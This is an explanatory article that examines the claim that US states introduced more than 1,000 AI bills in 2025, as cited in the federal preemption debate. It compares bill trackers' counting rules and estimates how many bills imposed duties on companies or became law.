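# The "more than 1,000 state AI bills" figure in the 2025 fight over federal preemption

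## Who said that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills, and what were they arguing for?

In 2025, people who wanted Congress to stop American states from regulating artificial intelligence (AI) often said that state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year. They argued that companies faced, or would soon face, different rules in every state. Critics accepted that the bills existed but disputed their significance. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), an association of consumer groups, replied that very few bills become law, and that most of the AI bills had little substance or covered only particular sectors. It supported this by citing Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House.

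Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The moratorium, the best-known preemption proposal of 2025, would have barred states from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years without putting any federal rules in their place. Supporters feared a "patchwork", meaning state AI laws so different that a company working nationally could not reasonably comply with all of them. An introduced bill has been filed in a legislature, which may never debate it. Nobody has to comply with it unless it becomes an enacted law, which requires the legislature to pass it and, usually, the governor to sign it.

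### The fight over preemption, 2025 to 2026

The moratorium started in the House of Representatives, where the Commerce Committee approved it in May 2025 during a 26-hour session, as part of that year's large budget bill, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). In the Senate, provisions in such a bill must relate directly to the budget, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, recast the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. In the committee's June press release, *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support for Commerce Committee’s AI*, Cruz's staff described the result as an "optional" $500 million programme for states.

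On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the preemption provision. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had hesitated at the last minute, the Washington Examiner later reported in *Trump signs executive order limiting state regulation of AI*. In November Republican leaders tried again, hoping to use the annual defence bill. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, described them as once more "shopping language" to colleagues. Congress passed the bill without the provision.

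President Donald Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the commerce secretary to identify "onerous" state laws. He also made states with such laws ineligible for part of their remaining broadband funding. An executive order is not a statute, and Trump also asked his advisers to draft legislation. The White House published their recommendations on 20 March 2026 as the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

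Several bills and drafts followed. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Gizmodo reported that Blackburn, whose doubts had helped sink the 2025 version, agreed with the White House to put a moratorium into a package of online safety bills. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that by September, Senate negotiators had a draft that combined preemption with a federal duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models.

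None of this had become law by December 2026. The leading House bill is now the FRONTIER Act, also from Obernolte and Trahan, which is much narrower than the moratorium. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the bill would bar states from placing new duties on developers (organisations that build AI systems) for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. States could still regulate deployers (organisations that use AI systems in their business) and protect minors. On 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. Democrats take control of the House in January, so a ban like the one proposed in 2025 now looks less likely.

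### From 781 bills to 1,000

Supporters of federal preemption were citing a count of state AI bills before the House took up the moratorium. In March 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan. It proposed that AI companies voluntarily share data with the federal government and in return get relief from the "781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" that states had introduced so far that year.

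The lawyer Oliver Roberts quoted that request on 31 March in an approving opinion article, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). Roberts made a stronger claim than OpenAI had, writing that the patchwork "has already unfolded" and that under the several hundred bills companies "could be subject to 50 different AI safety standards". The article mentioned some enacted laws, including one in Colorado and 18 in California, but the 50 standards were a forecast about pending bills, which Roberts presented as something that had already happened.

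The round number appeared on 9 May, when Frazier and Thierer (2025) wrote in *1,000 AI Bills*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that one thousand AI bills "have already been introduced just over four months into 2025", or almost eight a day. Kevin Frazier was a fellow at the University of Texas law school, and Adam Thierer was a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They wanted Congress to set a national standard that overrode state rules or, if that proved too hard, to declare a "learning period moratorium" on new ones.

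Their article is more careful than most later uses of the figure. They wrote "AI-related bills", which describes only the bills' subject matter. They noted that the "vast majority" were state bills, so the thousand included some from outside the state legislatures. They conceded that not all would pass. They also praised some of the bills: proposals to study how governments use AI, promote its use in government, or protect the public's access to computing power, as a Montana law signed that April does.

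Their main example of a burdensome bill was New York's RAISE Act, which would have required large AI laboratories to undergo a yearly outside inspection. They added that the act "is just one out of 1,000 bills". A reader could easily take this to mean that the other 999 would impose similar burdens, though they had themselves described very different bills. They asserted that most state AI bills "look to preemptively regulate in some fashion", but gave no figure.

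The R Street Institute's explainer *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* repeated the number directly after a sentence about sparing businesses a patchwork of differing state laws. The wording is still neutral (more than 1,000 "AI-related bills" in five months, most of them from the states), and only the placement links the number to the patchwork.

### Supporters who did without the number

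Many of the moratorium's most prominent backers did not rely on a bill count. Cruz is the clearest example. In June 2025 he defended the Senate provision as a "reasonable investment in American innovation and jobs". On 10 September, in a statement the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Sen. Cruz*, he called for a federal framework to prevent "a patchwork of burdensome AI regulation, including often-conflicting state AI regulations". Neither statement includes a bill count, and neither do his quoted remarks at the December signing.

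The trade groups whose statements Cruz's committee collected in June also based their arguments on the number of states, which doesn't depend on how many bills legislators file. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that a patchwork would hit small businesses hardest because they lack the resources to deal with conflicting rules. The National Association of Manufacturers warned of a "fifty-state patchwork". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar argument to a Senate committee in May, saying it was hard to see how the company could comply with "50 different sets of regulation".

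Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, shared the worry voiced by industry and Republicans. He signed the state's broad AI law in 2024 while warning that a patchwork of such laws would create "a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI", and he asked Congress to step in. His argument and the Chamber's depend on what the enacted laws require, so showing that the 1,000 figure is misleading does not answer them.

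### The draft order, the signed order and the fact sheet

The figure entered government documents in late 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says He'll Sign Executive Order Curbing State AI Rules* (2025) noted that reporters had seen a draft executive order in November. In the opening section of the text that circulated that month, the drafters counted "over 1,000 AI bills" in state legislatures and wrote that these "threaten to undermine" the industry's innovative culture. They dropped the earlier wording "AI-related" and treated all the bills as a threat, making no exception for the study commissions and pro-AI measures that Frazier and Thierer had welcomed.

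Even so, the draft distinguished the thousand bills, which it presented as a future danger, from the patchwork. It used the word "patchwork" a few sentences later, after complaints about a California disclosure law and Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, to refer to enacted state laws like those two.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, warned in a post on X on 8 December of 50 regulatory regimes "often in contradiction with each other" and added, "Indeed, this is already happening." He supported this by citing the more than 1,000 bills that states had proposed. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative media-monitoring project, quoted the post.

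Three days later, beside Trump at the signing, Sacks said that "over a thousand bills" to regulate AI were going through state legislatures "right now", according to Wichita Liberty's summary of the transcript, *Trump Signs Executive Order Centralizing AI Regulation Under Federal Control*. Fischler's *Trump signs order to block states from regulating AI* also reported that Sacks spoke of more than 1,000 pending bills. "Right now" was an exaggeration, because most state legislatures had finished their sessions for the year by December. Sacks added that over 100 of the bills had already passed, which is a more useful figure because passed bills are the ones that matter to a company's lawyers.

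The order that Trump signed that evening contains no bill count. The official text, published in the Federal Register (2025), drops the sentence about 1,000 bills and opens its case against the states with a different argument: "State-by-State regulation by definition creates a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". This is a claim about federalism, and a count of bills could neither confirm nor refute it. It also doesn't address whether companies can comply with the rules, since a company might satisfy fifty different sets with a single compliance programme but be unable to satisfy three that conflict. The drafters also removed the attack on California's disclosure law and specified that the legislation Trump was asking for should leave alone state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the government's own use of AI.

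The White House repeated the number the same day in *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet about the order. In it, officials counted "over 1,000 different AI bills" in the state legislatures and wrote that these bills were producing a patchwork of reporting duties, disclosure duties and other rules.

Read literally, that is wrong, because introducing a bill creates no rule, disclosure or reporting requirement. A charitable reader might take it as shorthand for "have introduced over 1,000 bills, some of which are now law and differ from one another". That could well be true, but the evidence for it would be the hundred or so enacted laws. The word "different" is also new, and it suggests a thousand separate ideas, although legislators often file the same text more than once.

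Formal statements from companies and officials shifted over the year from describing bills as proposals to describing them as law. In March, OpenAI asked for relief from proposed bills. By December, the White House was presenting proposed bills as if they were rules already in force. The shift was not entirely steady, since Roberts had already treated pending bills and an existing patchwork of laws as one thing in March.

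### Did the figure change anything?

HSToday's *White House Issues Executive Order to Establish National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, from a homeland security news site, repeated the fact sheet's claim almost unchanged, including that the introduced bills were "creating differing requirements". When the White House released its legislative framework in March 2026, supporters of the framework cited larger numbers. The small-business advocate Karen Kerrigan, quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *President Trump Introduces National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework Aiming for Federal Oversight* (2026), cited "more than 1,500 AI-related bills" at state and local level and warned of a "fragmented regulatory patchwork". James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, spoke of "thousands of AI-related bills" over several years. These totals cover different places and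 periods, so comparing them does not show growth.

It is much harder to say whether the figure persuaded anyone. Frazier and Thierer credited the idea of a moratorium to an R Street report of May 2024, a year before the count reached 1,000, so the idea did not come from the figure. The House committee approved its version within a week of their article, but the timing alone does not show that the article influenced any votes. The Senate rejected the moratorium less than two months later, when the figure was in wide use.

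That vote is also an imperfect measure of how well the argument worked. Cruz voted to strike the provision after his compromise with Blackburn collapsed, so the 99 included at least one committed supporter of preemption. Trump's order gave Sacks much of what he wanted, but it also came after months of lobbying by OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. Nobody outside the White House can separate the effect of the statistic from that of the lobbying.

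## Where did the number come from, and what do the trackers count?

Frazier and Thierer did not name a source for their figure of 1,000 bills in the text of their article. It almost certainly came from a bill tracker, a database that lists bills on a subject according to its own rules for what to include. Several trackers were running in spring 2025, and their totals differed widely.

The best clue is an earlier document, Thierer's (2025) *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. In it, Thierer told a House working group on 3 April that there had been more than 900 AI-related bills "across the United States" by the end of March, compared with 743 in all of 2024. Thierer named no tracker there either. But MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a web page from a government relations firm that follows bills for paying clients,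 lists 635 state bills and 107 federal ones for 2024, a total of 742. The one-bill difference means little, since the firm's own figures vary by that much. Its year-end review, *2025 State of State AI Policy*, lists 634 state bills for 2024.

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which represents the legislatures, also runs a large tracker, but its total is well below 1,000. In a press release of 14 May, five days after the Lawfare article, NCSL (2025) reported about 550 AI bills in at least 45 states and Puerto Rico.

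Later citations don't show where the number came from. On 21 May Thierer told a House subcommittee that there were "over 1,000 AI-related bills", citing in a footnote Dean Ball's February essay in Hyperdimensional, *The EU AI Act Is Coming to America*. The essay deals with algorithmic discrimination bills in about a dozen states and gives no national total. (Thierer may have meant the footnote to support the rest of his sentence, which said that many of the bills take a "top-down, bureaucratic approach".) The Washington Times (2025), reporting on the testimony, attributed the number to "some counts". In September Thierer (2025) repeated the number before another subcommittee, with a footnote that led back to the Lawfare article.

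MultiState is therefore the most likely source, but the evidence is a near-match between two totals for a different year, which isn't proof. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* quotes a later figure of "1,200" bills from David Sacks, which is also close to MultiState's total for 2025.

Frazier and Thierer's thousand bills included some that were not state bills. If the figure came from MultiState, those were probably bills in Congress. Federal bills made up 14% of MultiState's combined total for 2024. If the share was the same in May 2025, about 860 of the thousand would have been state bills. So the claim that *states* had introduced 1,000 bills was probably premature in May. It was correct when the White House made it in December, because MultiState had counted well over 1,100 state bills by then.

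### How a tracker arrives at a total

The fullest public account of how to build such a count comes from a joint project of the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, started with the text of state and federal bills from Open States, an open database run by the company Plural Policy. They limited the set to January 2023 through mid-April 2025 and used the most recent version of each bill.

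Next they searched for keywords such as "artificial intelligence", "automated decision systems", "deep fake", "facial recognition" and "large language model", along with close variants. A keyword search returns many irrelevant bills, so they kept a bill only if it contained "artificial intelligence", a phrase about automated decisions, or enough keywords, either in total or relative to its length. This removed bills such as Arizona's HB 2889, which concerns pornography and mentions facial recognition once.

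They then took out about 89 budget bills, which cover too many subjects to compare with the rest, and bills from Puerto Rico's legislature, which are mostly in Spanish and which their software could not process. That left 1,804 bills: 1,564 from the states and Washington, D.C., and 240 from Congress.

The filter keeps any bill that mentions "artificial intelligence" even once, however marginal the reference. Of the 1,804 bills, 245 were longer than 5,000 words, and often only a few sections of these contained any of the keywords. Pham and colleagues were trying to be stricter than trackers that accept any bill containing the phrase, but their rule accepts all of those bills too.

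After software finds the bills that contain a phrase, someone still has to decide which ones are about AI. The University of Denver's Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data (CAID) also uses Plural Policy's data, and sorts the results into two tiers. CAID's *Tracking AI Policy in the U.S. States* describes "core" bills, whose main subject is AI, and "adjacent" bills, which treat AI as a tool in another policy area, such as healthcare. The count depends heavily on which tiers are included. For Colorado, CAID lists 108 AI-related bills over several years, of which 38 are core.

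CAID's researchers compared their list with NCSL's and report that theirs includes every bill that appears on both. This is true of any two lists, so it does not show how many bills either one misses.

### What MultiState puts in

In a method note reprinted in MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), the firm's staff explain that they follow bills for hundreds of clients, each with its own reasons for caring about them. The staff sort these perspectives on AI into dozens of subtopics internally but merge them in the public count, which they did not design to measure regulation.

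The total covers a very broad range of bills. It includes bills on generative AI, but also bills on driverless cars and facial recognition, which states were legislating on well before ChatGPT. It also includes bills that set up groups to study AI policy, and budget items that encourage investment in AI or pay for teaching people to use it. Some of the bills would help AI companies. For example, "right to compute" bills protect access to computing power, and regulatory sandboxes let companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

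This is a sensible way for a firm with many clients to work. A carmaker wants to hear about a bill on autonomous vehicles, and a company that sells software to schools wants to hear about an education grant. But this means a bill can enter the total because it matters to only one kind of client. MultiState says in its note that the growing number of bills indicates how interested lawmakers are in AI, which is a fair description of what the number measures. The note is on the same web page as the totals, so anyone who took the number from there could have read it.

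### The trackers side by side

Two other broad counts were close to MultiState's. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), the Consumer Federation of America's reply to supporters of preemption, based one on a Vanderbilt AI Law Lab database compiled mainly through LegiScan, a legislative records service. The other is NCSL's total, which appears in *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a report from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit that works on data and AI policy.

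FPF's own count is much smaller because its staff looked for bills that could affect companies that build or use AI. They left out bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal law, and bills on subjects such as elections, housing, agriculture and public education. They kept bills on government use of AI that were likely to place requirements on private vendors.

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) has an even narrower list, limited to bills that apply to private organisations across many sectors. IAPP staff describe it as a guide to possible upcoming obligations. The list would help a company decide whether it needs a general AI compliance programme.

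The Brookings Institution, a think tank, is the outlier. Its *How different states are approaching AI* reports 260 AI-related measures, about a quarter of the total Vanderbilt reported six weeks later, although the two descriptions of what was counted sound equally broad.

| Operator | Purpose | Rule of inclusion | Date | 2025 count | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Following bills for clients | Anything AI-related, including driverless cars, facial recognition and budget items | 21 November; year's end | 1,136; 1,208 | MultiState |
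| NCSL | Information for state legislatures | AI-related bills, from government use to elections and criminal use | By October | 1,033 | Gluck and colleagues |
| Vanderbilt AI Law Lab | Database of AI legislation | State AI bills active in 2025 | 11 August | 1,065 | Winters and Weiland |
| CAID | Public and research use | Bills with AI as the main subject ("core") | Full year | 657 | CAID |
| Brookings | Policy research | Measures related to AI | 27 June | 260 | Brookings |
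| FPF | Finding bills that matter to industry | Bills that could directly or indirectly affect private AI development and use | October | 210, in 42 states | Gluck and colleagues |
| IAPP | Helping organisations plan for compliance | Private-sector bills that apply across sectors | July | 56 | Winters and Weiland |

The high and low numbers measure different things, so the low ones do not show that the high ones are wrong. The lowest number is not the most accurate measure of regulation either. The IAPP list leaves out bills that would stop health insurers from using AI to deny claims, although an insurer would certainly regard those bills as regulation.

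NCSL's total is 1,033 bills, but a second chart in the FPF supplement, which is meant to divide the same bills into two groups, adds up to only 980. The unexplained difference of 53 doesn't affect the argument over preemption, but it is a reason not to treat the last digits of any of these totals as exact.

### What makes the total go up or down

Companion bills are matching bills filed in both chambers of a legislature to produce a single law. New York and several other states use them. MultiState kept New York's companion bills separate in its list of introduced bills but merged them in its list of enacted laws, so dividing enacted laws by introduced bills understates the share of New York proposals that became law.

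Counting companion bills separately raises the national total modestly. In his September testimony, Thierer wrote that New York was considering more than 130 AI measures. If every one of them had a companion, counting each pair once would remove about 65 bills, or roughly 5% of MultiState's total for the year. Doing the same for other states with companion bills would lower the total further.

Bills that mention AI only in passing probably matter more. CAID's 657 core bills equal 54% to 64% of the three broad totals. The comparison is rough because CAID's researchers use different data and their own keywords, but it suggests that a large minority of the bills in a broad count deal mainly with something other than AI.

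Bills carried over from one year to the next also affect the totals. Most legislatures run on two-year sessions that begin in odd-numbered years, so carryover had little effect in 2025, when most were starting new sessions. (New Jersey and Virginia were exceptions.) It matters much more in 2026. Of the 44 states that MultiState lists as entering the second year of a session, 23 let unfinished bills continue. In the other 21, the old bills expired, and a legislator who still wanted one had to file it again. Either way, the same proposal can appear in both years' totals, so adding several years together will overstate the number of separate proposals.

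Vanderbilt avoids part of this problem by describing the bills in its database as "active" in 2025, which is not quite the same as "introduced." People who quote the 1,065 figure as the number of bills introduced blur that distinction.

The date of a count can matter as much as any of the counting rules. NCSL's total went from about 550 in mid-May to 1,033 by October. Many legislatures finish their work by early summer, so much of that rise probably came from NCSL's staff adding bills that had already been filed. Something similar happened the next year. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) found over 800 bills on NCSL's tracker on 20 March 2026, when MultiState's page showed nearly twice as many.

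MultiState's total also grew by 72 bills between 21 November and the end of 2025. Seven states were still in session on 21 November, so some of these bills may have been new. Others may have been older bills that MultiState's staff had only just classified as AI-related.

### Is the number growing?

MultiState counted fewer than 200 AI-related bills introduced in state legislatures in 2023, 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. Its count for 2026 had reached 1,561 bills in 45 states by March, according to a copy of the firm's page that Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, saved on March 20. Legislatures were still in session, so the full-year total will be higher.

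The number of state AI bills clearly rose, but the early part of MultiState's series exaggerates how fast. Between 2023 and 2025, MultiState's count grew more than sixfold, while CAID's doubled. CAID's researchers found 328 core AI bills in 2023, well above MultiState's figure for that year, even though CAID's definition is narrower. MultiState's coverage was probably thinner then, so some of the later growth would reflect better tracking.

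The jump from 2024 to 2025 is better supported. MultiState's total rose by 90%, and the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* cites NCSL's Chelsea Canada as saying that the 2025 number was more than twice the 2024 number. Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* put the 2024 total at nearly 700, close to MultiState's 635. But part of the increase is due to the legislative calendar, because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. Texas was among the five states with the most AI bills in 2025.

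The 2026 figure of 1,561 is more striking because those four states had no regular session that year. But 2026 is a carry-over year, and MultiState's total does not show how many of the bills were left over from 2025, so some of the increase from 1,208 to 1,561 may not be new proposals.

AI bills are also a small share of what state legislators file. Winters and Weiland compared the roughly 1,000 AI bills with the nearly 250,000 bills filed on all subjects in the previous legislative year, a ratio of about 0.4%. They took this as evidence that the number was unremarkable for such an important technology. The comparison puts the figure in proportion, but some of the AI bills could still be very demanding.

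"More than 1,000" is an accurate count of AI-related state bills for 2025. MultiState, NCSL and Vanderbilt gather their bills separately, and their totals range from 1,033 to 1,208. Their different dates and counting rules could easily explain that range. Brookings has the only broad count that disagrees, with a much lower total.

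## How many of the bills would have regulated AI companies, and how many became law?

Most of the bills in the "more than 1,000" figure would have placed no duty on any company. Estimates of how many would have done so range from a few dozen to about 300, mainly because the people sorting the bills disagree about which companies and which duties to count. The trackers counted bills related to AI, but some people who quoted the total treated every bill as regulation. For example, a week after the Senate struck out the moratorium, the law firm Goodwin wrote in *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025) that the ban would have stopped "more than 1,000 AI regulatory bills".

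### The low estimates

In mid-2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, asked in a forum post, *Has anyone done a breakdown of the various state-level AI bills*, how many of the bills were distinct from one another, how closely they concerned AI, how hard they would be to comply with and how many had passed. A reader pointed to a list of just over 200 state bills that a moratorium might override. Adler didn't think the list answered the question, and published an analysis a few days later.

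Adler looked at bills directly and drew on other people's analyses. Roughly 40% of the bills did not seem to be about AI at all. Of those that were, roughly 90% set no specific requirements for developers, and some would have helped the industry. Out of 1,000 bills, that leaves roughly 600 about AI, of which 60 set specific requirements for developers. Adler judged that it would be surprising if more than 40 or so bills a year mattered for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which only a few large developers build. Adler expected the vast majority of those 40 to fail.

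The 40% estimate has some independent support, because it leaves 60%, and CAID's "core" bills make up close to 60% of the broad totals. The step from 60 bills to 40 is harder to check because it depends on an opinion about which requirements matter.

Dean Ball reached a similar number, despite having warned about a "torrent" of state AI laws since 2024. In *What's up with the States?*, a Hyperdimensional essay written after the moratorium failed, Ball called the 1,000 figure "factually accurate" but wrote that the vast majority of the bills were "not worthy of concern". Some required a state agency to write a report. Others created penalties for people who knowingly spread malicious deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people), often duplicating existing law. That left "only several dozen bills that are substantively regulatory", which Ball still considered a lot. The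 essay does not list them, so readers can't see which bills Ball considered harmless and judge whether they agree.

Very few of the bills were specifically about frontier models. Ball knew of only two that dealt with catastrophic risks from them, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. That was probably an undercount, since Frazier and Thierer had mentioned similar proposals in Illinois and Massachusetts in May. Gluck and colleagues put about six of the 210 bills in FPF's narrower list (2.9%) in the category for frontier and foundation models. Most of Adler's 40 bills must therefore have been about other subjects but would also have affected the largest developers.

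### About 300 bills with duties for industry

Gluck and colleagues also sorted NCSL's much longer list by whether each bill would set an obligation for industry. They found that 295 bills (30.1%) would and 685 (69.9%) would not. This breakdown omits 53 of the NCSL bills. Including them would put the share that set obligations between 29% (if none of the 53 did) and 34% (if all did).

This is the best available test of Frazier and Thierer's claim that "most state AI bills look to preemptively regulate in some fashion". If regulating means placing duties on companies, they were wrong, because about seven in ten bills placed none. But "in some fashion" allows a broader reading. NCSL's categories for government use, criminal use, elections and child sexual abuse material make up 29% of its list. Together with the 30% that had industry obligations, these bills would be a majority if the two groups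 overlapped very little. However, many of the added bills would have bound state agencies or punished individuals, which has little to do with the burden on AI companies. Frazier and Thierer also made a weaker claim, that "many" of the bills would impose new obligations on algorithmic systems, and 295 bills are enough to support it.

A weakness of the sorting is that it treats every obligation alike. A bill that requires a chatbot to identify itself as software counts as much as one that requires a yearly outside audit. The result also depends heavily on which list is sorted. About 76% of the bills on FPF's own list, or roughly 160, set industry obligations. That is a little over half the number its staff found on NCSL's list. Bills on subjects FPF left out can still place duties on companies.

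Two counts of the bills that set up study groups differ widely. Pham and colleagues reported that roughly 30% of their 1,804 state and federal bills focused on setting up task forces, while NCSL put only 6% of its 2025 bills under "studies". Pham and colleagues included bills from 2023 and 2024, when more states may have been starting such groups, and they identified themes with topic modelling, which uses software to group texts by the words they share. NCSL's list has many subject categories, so a bill to study AI in schools might have gone under education. By either count, most of the bills that did not regulate companies did something other than set up a study. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, found that the largest group, 20% of the bills, concerned how state agencies buy, use and oversee AI.

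### Why Adler got 60 and the Forum got 300

Most of the gap between FPF's 295 and Adler's 60 comes from bills that regulate deployers, the companies that use AI. A bill that stops a health insurer from letting software deny claims, for example, sets an industry obligation but requires nothing of the company that built the software. FPF's count would include it, but Adler's would not, because Adler was counting requirements for developers.

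Of 26 laws enacted by November 2025 that contained private-sector mandates, MultiState listed 10 as applying to developers and 16 to deployers. If the introduced bills divided the same way, roughly 115 of FPF's 295 would have applied to developers. That is still nearly twice Adler's 60, but Adler used round percentages and counted only "specific" requirements. The final figure of 40 is lower because it covers only frontier development.

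The right number depends on whose burden is being measured. OpenAI would care most about Adler's 40 or 60, while a hospital chain or a large employer would find FPF's 295 more relevant. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a strong supporter of preemption, claimed only that "some" of the 1,000 proposals would impose significant costs on developers and deployers.

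### What the enacted laws do

By 21 November 2025, states had enacted 136 of the 1,136 AI-related bills that MultiState had counted. That is 12%, although the firm reported 10%. Its staff sorted the laws by what they require and who must comply, then updated the figures at the end of the year.

| What the law does | By 21 November | By year's end | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes | 65 | 67 | Texas SB 441, on sexual deepfakes |
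| Places mandates only on government | 19 | 22 | California SB 524, under which police must disclose AI-written reports |
| Contains no mandate | 26 | 27 | Mississippi SB 2426, which sets up a task force |
| Places mandates on private developers or deployers | 26 | 28 | California SB 53, on frontier models |
| Total | 136 | 144 | |

The 28 laws with private-sector mandates make up 2.3% of the 1,208 bills introduced that year. The count of 28 slightly understates how many laws bind companies, because a few deepfake laws also place duties on websites. Texas's law, for example, requires sites and apps to take down sexual deepfakes within 72 hours of a reasonable request.

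MultiState classed five of the 26 laws in its November report as broad:

- California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.
- California's AB 853 will, from 2027, stop platforms from knowingly offering generative AI systems that leave required hidden labels out of their output.
- California's AB 316 prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously.
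- Texas's HB 149 bans certain uses, such as encouraging self-harm or intentionally discriminating against a protected group.
- Utah's SB 332 extends the life of an existing disclosure law.

Even this short list is a generous count of new regulations. AB 316 removes a legal defence without requiring companies to do anything in advance, and the Utah law only keeps an older law in force. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December, belongs in the same category as SB 53.

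The other 21 laws were narrow, each covering one industry, profession or use. Six concerned companion chatbots or AI products that pose as health professionals. The remaining 15 applied to deployers, and some are very specific. A food delivery platform in California must let customers reach a human, and a public utility in Nevada may not leave it to AI to decide whether to cut off service in an emergency.

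Narrow laws can still burden large developers. Illinois's HB 1806 bars anyone from offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it, and it defines therapy to include services designed to "improve" a person's mental health. Ball asked how a general-purpose chatbot could lawfully respond to a user who says they feel lonely and wants cheering up. This law and a similar one in Nevada alarmed him more than SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A court might decide that a general chatbot is not "designed" to improve mental health. But Gluck and colleagues, who are much less hostile to state regulation, also thought the Illinois law might require developers to add safeguards to general-purpose models.

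The broadest proposals were the least successful. Algorithmic discrimination bills, modelled on Colorado's 2024 law SB 205, would have placed duties on companies that use AI for decisions such as hiring or lending. Legislators introduced dozens of them in 2025 and every one failed, according to *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, by Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues at New York University's Center on Technology Policy. Virginia's came closest, but the governor vetoed it. Texas legislators removed many of the private-sector mandates from HB 149 before passing it. Connecticut's senators cut SB 2 from a broad framework for high-risk AI to a bill mostly about transparency, and it still did not become law. A count of introduced bills therefore overstates both how many became law and how demanding those laws are.

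The Institute for Family Studies looked at a longer period and found that a lower share of laws regulated companies. It classed 33 of 276 AI-related laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 (12%) as containing rules specific to developers or deployers. Those 33 laws came from 12 states. The institute's list includes 43 budget laws, which lower the percentage. It probably also used a stricter definition, since MultiState found 28 such laws in 2025 alone.

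### Why totals for 2025 run from 20 laws to 219

Sources agree even less on how many AI laws states passed in 2025 than on how many bills they introduced. At the low end, Gluck and colleagues counted 20 laws, excluding any that concern only the government's own use of AI. They counted a bill as enacted once both chambers had passed it, so nine of the 20 were still waiting for a governor's signature. Five of those nine appear in MultiState's November list of private-sector mandates, and a sixth, the RAISE Act, became law in December. The other three, California's SB 7, SB 11 and AB 1064, are missing from MultiState's list, which suggests that they never became law. If so, the final total by FPF's rules would be 17.

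The Transparency Coalition (2025), an advocacy group, counted 73 laws by late October, and Jamison and Palacios Figueroa gave a figure of roughly 100 for the year. MultiState and the New York University researchers, who both define AI laws broadly, arrived at 144 and 159. (MultiState's tracker page now gives 145.)

| Source | Date | Bills | Laws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gluck and colleagues | October | 210 | 20, including 9 unsigned | 10% |
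| Brookings | 27 June | 260 | 22 | 8% |
| IAPP, reported by Winters and Weiland | July | 56 | 6 | 11% |
| Transparency Coalition | Late October | Nearly 600 | 73 | 12% |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | Full year | More than 1,000 | About 100 | 10% |
| MultiState | Full year | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| Brennen and colleagues | Full year | Not given | 159 | Not given |
| Vanderbilt, reported by Winters and Weiland | 11 August | 1,065 | 219 | 21% |

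Apart from Vanderbilt's, the shares of bills that became law fall between 8% and 12%, even though the totals differ widely. A tracker with a narrow rule for what to count leaves out both bills and laws, so the share varies much less than the totals.

Brookings' count of 22 laws is hard to reconcile with the other counts. Its data for 27 June include no signed laws on intimate deepfakes or elections, while Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, put the total for all AI laws at 121 by 1 July 2025. The four days between those dates can't explain the gap. Brookings' database was probably missing laws or had not caught up with governors' signatures.

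Vanderbilt's count of 219 laws is too high to fit the other counts. Vanderbilt counted fewer bills than MultiState but found about 50% more laws, so a broader definition of AI doesn't seem to explain the difference. Its database may contain more budget acts and other routine measures that usually pass.

In the Consumer Federation of America's fact-check, Winters and Weiland used Vanderbilt's data to argue that "very few" AI bills became law. They were right that most failed. But MultiState puts the average enactment rate for all state bills at under 15%, so a rate of 21% would mean that AI bills became law unusually often. MultiState's 12% figure for AI bills supports their argument better than the 21% they used.

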